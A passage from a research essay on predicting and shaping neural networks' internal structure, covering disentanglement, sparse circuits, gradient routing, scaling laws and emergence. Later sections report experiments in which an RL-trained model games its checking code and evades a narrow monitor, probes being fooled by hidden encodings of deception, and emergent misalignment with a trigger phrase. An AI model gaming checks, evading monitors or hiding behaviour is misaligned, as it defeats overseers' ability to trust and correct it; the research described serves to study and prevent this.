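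Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the models and the data. A simple case shows why. Let size z₁ and brightness z₂ be independent and follow the same bell curve, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Now define two mixtures:

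u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The mixtures u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve as z₁ and z₂. For any network that draws pictures from z₁ and z₂, another network can recover z₁ and z₂ from the mixtures and draw the same pictures with the same probabilities. Unlabelled pictures therefore can't be used to distinguish between the two descriptions, however many there are, even though changing u₁ alone changes both size and brightness.

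The same problem arises with other distributions if the network can be nonlinear. One can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, mix the two as above, and then undo the stretching. The two resulting variables are independent and have the original distributions, but each depends on both factors.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with the leading methods. The methods enforced the properties that their loss terms encouraged, but those terms described independence rather than the factors people had in mind. The researchers could not pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree. More disentanglement also didn't necessarily reduce the amount of data needed to learn later tasks.

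Identifiability theory studies which assumptions allow the data to determine the factors. Suppose each factor is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and the data are weighted sums of the factors. Then the mixture u₁ can reach its maximum of √2 only when both factors are 1, which forces the mixture u₂ to be 0. The two mixtures are therefore dependent, so a method that searches for independent sums can reject them. This works only because the data are assumed to be weighted sums, which rules out nonlinear stretching.

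An extra observation can also help. Suppose that in pictures taken outdoors, the variance of size is 4 and the variance of brightness is still 1. The mixtures u₁ and u₂ then have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in those pictures, so someone who knows which pictures were taken outdoors can rule them out. Theorists have extended this idea to nonlinear networks, provided that the distributions of the factors vary with the extra observation in enough different ways. The designer no longer has to label the factors, but must supply conditions that affect them differently and assume that they are otherwise independent.

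### Removing most of the connections

A designer can also make a structure simple without saying what any part of it should do. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training transformers on Python code with nearly all their weights at zero. After each update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until the sparsest models kept only about one weight in a thousand. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream.

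To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well with all other components fixed at their average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. Disabling only a task's circuit severely damaged performance.

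The complete circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections, including those used for other tasks.

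Another circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text to detect whether a list is nested and so needs two closing brackets. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore correctly predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed model size, removing more weights made circuits smaller but raised the training loss. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights reduced both circuit size and loss. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a problem in November 2026. Gao and colleagues don't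 expect sparse models to match the most capable models, so they also trained sparse models to imitate ordinary ones and have early results on two tasks.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) could not explain most individual weights in the models they tested. They removed single weights and had a language model write a short rule for when each one mattered. They accepted a rule if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered most of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered little. On new text, rules held up for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

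*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces Gao and colleagues' main results but presents evidence that the circuits differ from the model's actual computations. The search for a small circuit rewards any subset of components that gets the answers right, though the whole model may reach them differently. Gao and colleagues accept that fixing components at their average is an imperfect test of whether a circuit matches the model's computations.

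### Choosing where knowledge is stored

Gradient routing specifies where a network learns something and leaves open how. In its simplest form, it multiplies the usual weight change, −ηδⱼaᵢ, by a mask m, which is 1 or 0 depending on the weight and the example:

change in weight = −η m δⱼaᵢ

If, for texts about viruses, m is 1 only in a chosen region of the network, then only that region learns from those texts. The designer has to label texts, which is much easier than describing how a network should represent virology. This is a fourth option, in addition to the three in the original argument (architectures, labels for hidden units and loss terms).

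Cloud and colleagues first tried the method on a network that compressed handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed them. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the numbers and 5–9 to the other, and penalized large values. A separate decoder trained on the second half alone could reconstruct 5–9, but produced nearly the same output for all digits from 0 to 4.

Cloud and colleagues also found that routing a few examples to one region of a network could attract related knowledge to the same region. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. The output tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this effect absorption. Once a region helps to predict a kind of text, it also reduces the error on similar unlabelled text, so the other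 weights receive a smaller signal to learn from that text.

Deleting a region could still damage the rest of the network. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens. Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text. After a little more training, which included two virology examples, the increases were 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on ordinary text.

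Later versions reduced this damage. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each block for biology. They also switched these parts off for some of the other articles, so that the model learned to work without them. The method used about 5–6% more computation. After the reserved parts were deleted, the model needed 350 steps of retraining to relearn biology, the same number as a model trained without articles on biology and related fields. A model made to "unlearn" biology after training needed only 50.

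In a smaller bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues measured how much the weights reserved for English learned from unlabelled Spanish text. Those weights learned as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model learns from 965,000, or about 0.7% as many.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Any combination of modules can be switched on, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting modules had almost the same effect as leaving the corresponding data out of training. When half the data had no labels, a model with 800 million parameters performed as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model does with 60% of its training. The figure was 85%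 when they filtered out the labelled texts instead.

Complete separation can harm a model. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an experiment that trained one set of neurons on repeated texts and another on all other texts. Even before any deletion, the model performed worse than an ordinary one, apparently because it needed some neurons that learn from everything. Roland and colleagues avoided this by letting the shared weights also learn from some of the specialised texts.

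Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate, and adds that the company has not used the method in any production model. Even when the method works, the designer knows which subject a module covers but not how its neurons represent it.

### Reading the structure afterwards

Perhaps designers don't need to specify structure if they can interpret it after training and correct what they don't like. Cammarata estimates that most neurons in current language models have one main function, and the nested-list circuit shows that a good interpretation of a circuit can predict mistakes. This is a strong objection, because recognising a structure that already exists is easier than writing down one that nobody knows.

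A probe's reading can become unreliable if training optimises against it. Suppose a developer adds a penalty whenever a probe detects deception. Gradient descent can lower the penalty by making the model less deceptive, or by encoding deception in a way the probe misses. Concept bottlenecks show that a network can meet a training target without having the intended structure, since their units score well on the concept labels while carrying other information to the classifier. Cammarata similarly warns against optimising a score for how clean a network's neurons are.

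The clearest experiment used a monitor that reads a model's outputs rather than its hidden layers. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. The model returned both its answer and the code that checked it, so it could cheat by changing the code. The monitor recognised only one kind of cheating, replacing the check with one that always passes. When Ward and colleagues penalised the attempts it flagged, the model stopped cheating in that way, and someone relying on the monitor would have concluded that the cheating had stopped. But on about 26% of attempts, the model removed the rule against using a number twice.

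Ward and colleagues then used the same monitor for gradient routing. They let only a removable set of neurons learn from the flagged attempts and left the reward unchanged, so the model gained nothing by evading the monitor. After they deleted those neurons, the model almost never cheated. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

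The method can fail if what the removable neurons learn from detected cheating doesn't carry over to other kinds of cheating. Ward and colleagues also chose tasks in which penalties were known to backfire, and did not measure how often they backfire in practice. A probe of the hidden layers might be easier or harder to evade than their monitor.

Developers can avoid training directly against a reading by using it only to inspect finished models. If they discard every model that fails and train another, they still select for models that pass, including any that pass because the reading misses something. This selection is much weaker than gradient descent because developers are choosing among a few finished networks, while gradient descent adjusts every weight to improve the score.

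## Why internal structure is hard to predict in advance

A developer knows the architecture, the data, the loss and the update rule before training starts, and can record every weight and activation along the way. As Simon and colleagues write, "nothing about the learning process is hidden". With the same seed and order of examples, training produces the same network each time, apart from rounding differences between machines. A developer can therefore find out what the hidden layers will contain by running the training and inspecting the result.

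Simulating a network's full training run takes as much computation as training it, and the result comes too late to affect the decision to train it. A useful forecast has to take less computation. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than hidden information, because the weights all affect one another's gradients and nobody has a simple description of the data. Forecasters can ignore more of this complexity for some predictions than for others. Researchers can forecast a large model's average loss quite well, its abilities less well, and its internal mechanisms hardly at all.

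### Scaling laws

The loss of a language model falls smoothly as developers add weights, data and computation. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the curve as a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain at any scale, because text is partly unpredictable. A model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens should reach 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss to about 1.81.

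To use such a law, developers train several small models, fit a curve to their results and extend it to larger models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on unseen code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

However, the exponents come from measurements. Simon and colleagues report that no theory can reliably derive them from the data and architecture in realistic settings. Proposed explanations for the exponents include the number of dimensions in the data, superposition, and power laws in the tasks.

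A fitted curve also applies only to one way of building and training models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired public training recipes with public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. In small training runs, the newer data reduced the computation needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Someone who extended a curve from 2019 would have greatly overestimated the computation a 2025 model needed.

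### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The losses are given as log-perplexity, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity is the ordinary language-model loss, averaged over the tokens.

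Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

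Standard scaling laws suggest that if computation grows by the same factor every year, the loss will fall by less each year, because the part of the loss above the constant term shrinks by a fixed percentage.

OpenAI's chart plots the loss against dates, so it does not show that a scaling law failed. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against computation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes a mundane explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, while the results of two years of research appeared together in one model. The earlier part of the curve fits this explanation, since the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

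Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurements. The sample of code was small, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons between early and later models. That change came in 2024, so it is unlikely to have caused a bend in 2026.

If gw is right, a forecaster with the correct curve for each recipe would still have missed the acceleration. Scaling laws predict the loss for a planned training run, but not when a company will fix its pretraining or how efficient methods not yet invented will be.

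### From loss to abilities

Even with a good forecast of a model's loss, researchers must still predict what the model will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss curve. Later training also changes the relation between loss and ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but is unaffected by the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

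Open-weight models show the same drift over time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compares reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their scores on a combined capability index rose about half as fast (range 35% to 75%) as those of the best open-weight models.

Some abilities also seem to arrive suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on one set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion weights, and then improved sharply.

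Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that how researchers score the answers can create the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. Each model in the table has enough extra computation to halve the loss per token.

| Loss per token | Probability of each correct token | Probability that all ten are correct |
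|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The loss follows a perfect power law, but someone who scored only complete answers would see almost no success from the two smallest models and then a rapid rise. Measuring the probability of each token would have revealed the progress early. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most reported cases of emergence came from all-or-nothing scores of this kind, though about 8% of the sharpest jumps in a large collection of tests did not.

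This helps a forecaster who already has the test and its answers, but not one trying to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. A smooth score for a task also doesn't show which mechanism produces it, since a network could improve steadily by memorising more cases.

### Abilities that depend on the seed

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that random variation between training runs can also produce sudden jumps. Researchers usually train only one or a few models of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers of many sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that failed.

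As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. If that share goes from 20% at one size to 80% at a larger one, a researcher who trains a single model of each size will probably see a failure and then a success. The researcher may conclude that the ability needs the larger size, even though one in five of the smaller models would have it too. But no model with fewer than three layers in one series, or fewer than two attention heads per layer in another, could handle the longer numbers, and the successful group appeared abruptly at those minimum sizes.

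Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the largest loss on any token in the answer, which changes continuously, and the two groups remained, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. This counts against the view that a better metric always removes the jump, and against treating the size at which one model succeeds as the size the ability requires.

A second experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. The researchers gave its last attention layer and output weights new random values, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They repeated this with 80 random seeds. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format. With 10%, some scored near zero and others reached at least 25%, the score for random guessing. With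 more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or above. For a model three times as large, 10% was enough for all runs to score in that range.

The 80 models' training losses formed a single smooth group, even where their exam results split into two groups. A scaling law could therefore have forecast the loss accurately without showing which models would fail. This experiment restarted only the top of a trained model, so it may understate or overstate how much complete training runs would differ.

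In a third experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. The training sentences allowed two rules, one based on grammatical structure and the other on word order. With six layers and training text that mostly favoured the structural rule, most random seeds produced models that followed it on every test sentence, but some produced models that always followed the word-order rule. Most three-layer models scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. The larger models were more systematic, but a forecaster could not have predicted which rule a given run would learn.

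Training a small model with the same seed doesn't help predict a large model's internal structure. Zhao and colleagues note that the random weights a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each outcome from many small runs, but those probabilities may be different for the large run.

### How induction heads form

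A well-documented mechanism that appears abruptly is the induction head, an attention head that helps a language model continue a sequence it has seen before in the same text. Suppose a story introduces a character called Zorin Vale and later mentions "Zorin" again. The model can predict "Vale" as follows:

1. In an early layer, one attention head adds to each position information about the token just before it. The position of "Vale" now carries the information that it follows "Zorin".
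2. At the second "Zorin", a head in a later layer gives high scores to earlier positions that follow "Zorin". The position of "Vale" matches.
3. The later head, which is the induction head, copies "Vale" from that position and so raises its probability as the next token.

None of these steps depends on the particular name, so they also work for names that never occurred in the training data. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers, and each does little here without the other, which probably contributes to how abruptly it forms. In the deep linear network, a pattern that is weak in both layers likewise grows slowly and then quickly.

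In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked how induction heads form during training. They measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how much it benefits from more context. This advantage rose sharply during a short period early in training, just as induction heads formed, and the loss curve showed a small bump at the same time. Single-layer models went through this change only when the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer could compare a token with the token just before an earlier position.

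The altered architecture is good evidence that the mechanism caused the change in small models. For the largest models, with 13 billion weights, the evidence is mostly that the mechanism and the change occurred together.

Nobody could have predicted induction heads from a scaling law. The bump in the loss curve as they form is small compared with the total fall in the loss, and a curve fitted to finished models of different sizes doesn't show it. But once Olsson and colleagues had described induction heads, other researchers knew to expect them in the next transformer and roughly when they would form. Simon and colleagues add that the discovery prompted mathematical work on how such heads arise. Forecasts based on precedent work only for mechanisms that someone has already found.

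### Fine-tuning with unexpected effects

Fine-tuning can have surprising effects, even though it seems easier to predict because the starting network already exists. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning the flaws. The examples contained no opinions about people or AI.

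The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it wished for. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore wasn't enough, and the apparent intention behind it mattered. In another version, the assistant wrote flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The misaligned answers then appeared almost exclusively with that phrase, so a test without it would have missed them.

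Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) looked for the cause inside the model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that had become more active also responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's activations reduced them.

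This may explain why narrow training had a broad effect. The loss covered only the code, but one way to make careless or malicious code more likely is to make the assistant resemble such a character. The same feature also affects answers about other subjects. In November 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that fine-tuning reuses neurons from pretraining, which fits this explanation. Fine-tuning that mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features will also affect whatever else those features influence.

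A developer could therefore improve the forecast by inspecting the starting model. The OpenAI team found that the activity of its feature could help predict which fine-tuned models would become misaligned, but they identified the feature after seeing the behaviour. Predicting the result from the code examples alone would have required knowing that the model had such a feature, that the examples would strengthen it, and that this would outweigh other ways of lowering the loss.

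### The case for a theory of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that forecasts will improve because a mathematical theory of training is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with physics, and offer five lines of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified cases exactly, such as deep linear networks.
- Very wide or deep networks approach limits that are easier to analyse than any finite network.
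- Simple laws describe aggregate measurements, with scaling laws as the best-known example.
- Theorists can separate the effects of settings such as width and learning rate, as in μP.
- Networks with different architectures often behave alike. Given the same random noise, several kinds of image generator produce nearly identical pictures.

Some of this theory predicts facts about a network's internal structure before training. In the two-layer linear network, the strengths a and b of a pattern change at the rates b(s − ab) and a(s − ab). The squares a² and b² therefore both change at the rate 2ab(s − ab), so a² − b² stays constant. If a starts at 3, b starts at 0 and the target s is 20, training must end with a = 5 and b = 4, because ab must reach 20 while a² − b² stays at its starting value of 9. Similar conservation laws hold for nonlinear networks with certain symmetries, although the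 randomness and finite steps of real training weaken them.

Sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most steeply curved direction, can also be predicted. If the curvature in some direction is λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the lowest point by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 15 makes this factor −0.5, so the weights overshoot but get closer. A curvature of 25 makes it −1.5, so each overshoot is larger than the last. Overshoots start to grow when the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers train typical networks on all the data at every step, the sharpness rises to about this limit and stays there, because the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. The sharpness late in training can therefore be predicted from the learning rate, whatever the pictures or texts are about.

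Sceptics object that decades of work have not produced a theory. Simon and colleagues answer that large networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that many more researchers now work on the problem. Sceptics also object that language models are too complicated. Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of one part can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole, as μP already is for choosing learning rates. They agree with critics that the field also needs a theory of data.

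Others expect AI to understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues think human experts are more likely to make the breakthroughs, with AI's help. They add that people overseeing AI will need a theory they can follow. That need is a reason to want such a theory, but it doesn't make a compact one more likely to exist.

The programme aims mainly at coarse statistics, and its proponents accept that such a theory can't explain by itself what a network's features mean. For example, nobody can write down a formula that tells cats from dogs using pixel values, which is why people train networks to do it, and a theory stated in formulas has trouble describing what such a network has learned. The proponents leave the task of explaining features to researchers who study individual mechanisms.

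### What remains unpredicted

Theory can sometimes predict which distinctions in meaning a network will learn from the statistics of its data. For example, the theory of deep linear networks predicts that a network will separate animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. This prediction is possible because someone listed the properties of every item, and the strength of each distinction can easily be calculated from that list. Nobody has such a list for the text used to train a language model. With a better theory of data, researchers could therefore use learning mechanics to answer some questions about features that they can't answer now.

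Some features of a network's internal structure depend on chance. In modular addition, for example, the frequencies a particular run will use can't be predicted from the task. For some purposes this hardly matters, because every choice of frequencies gives the same sums. Chance matters much more in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where the random seed determines whether a model can add longer numbers or which grammatical rule it follows. In such cases the best forecast before training may be a probability, and estimating it for a large model would take many expensive runs.
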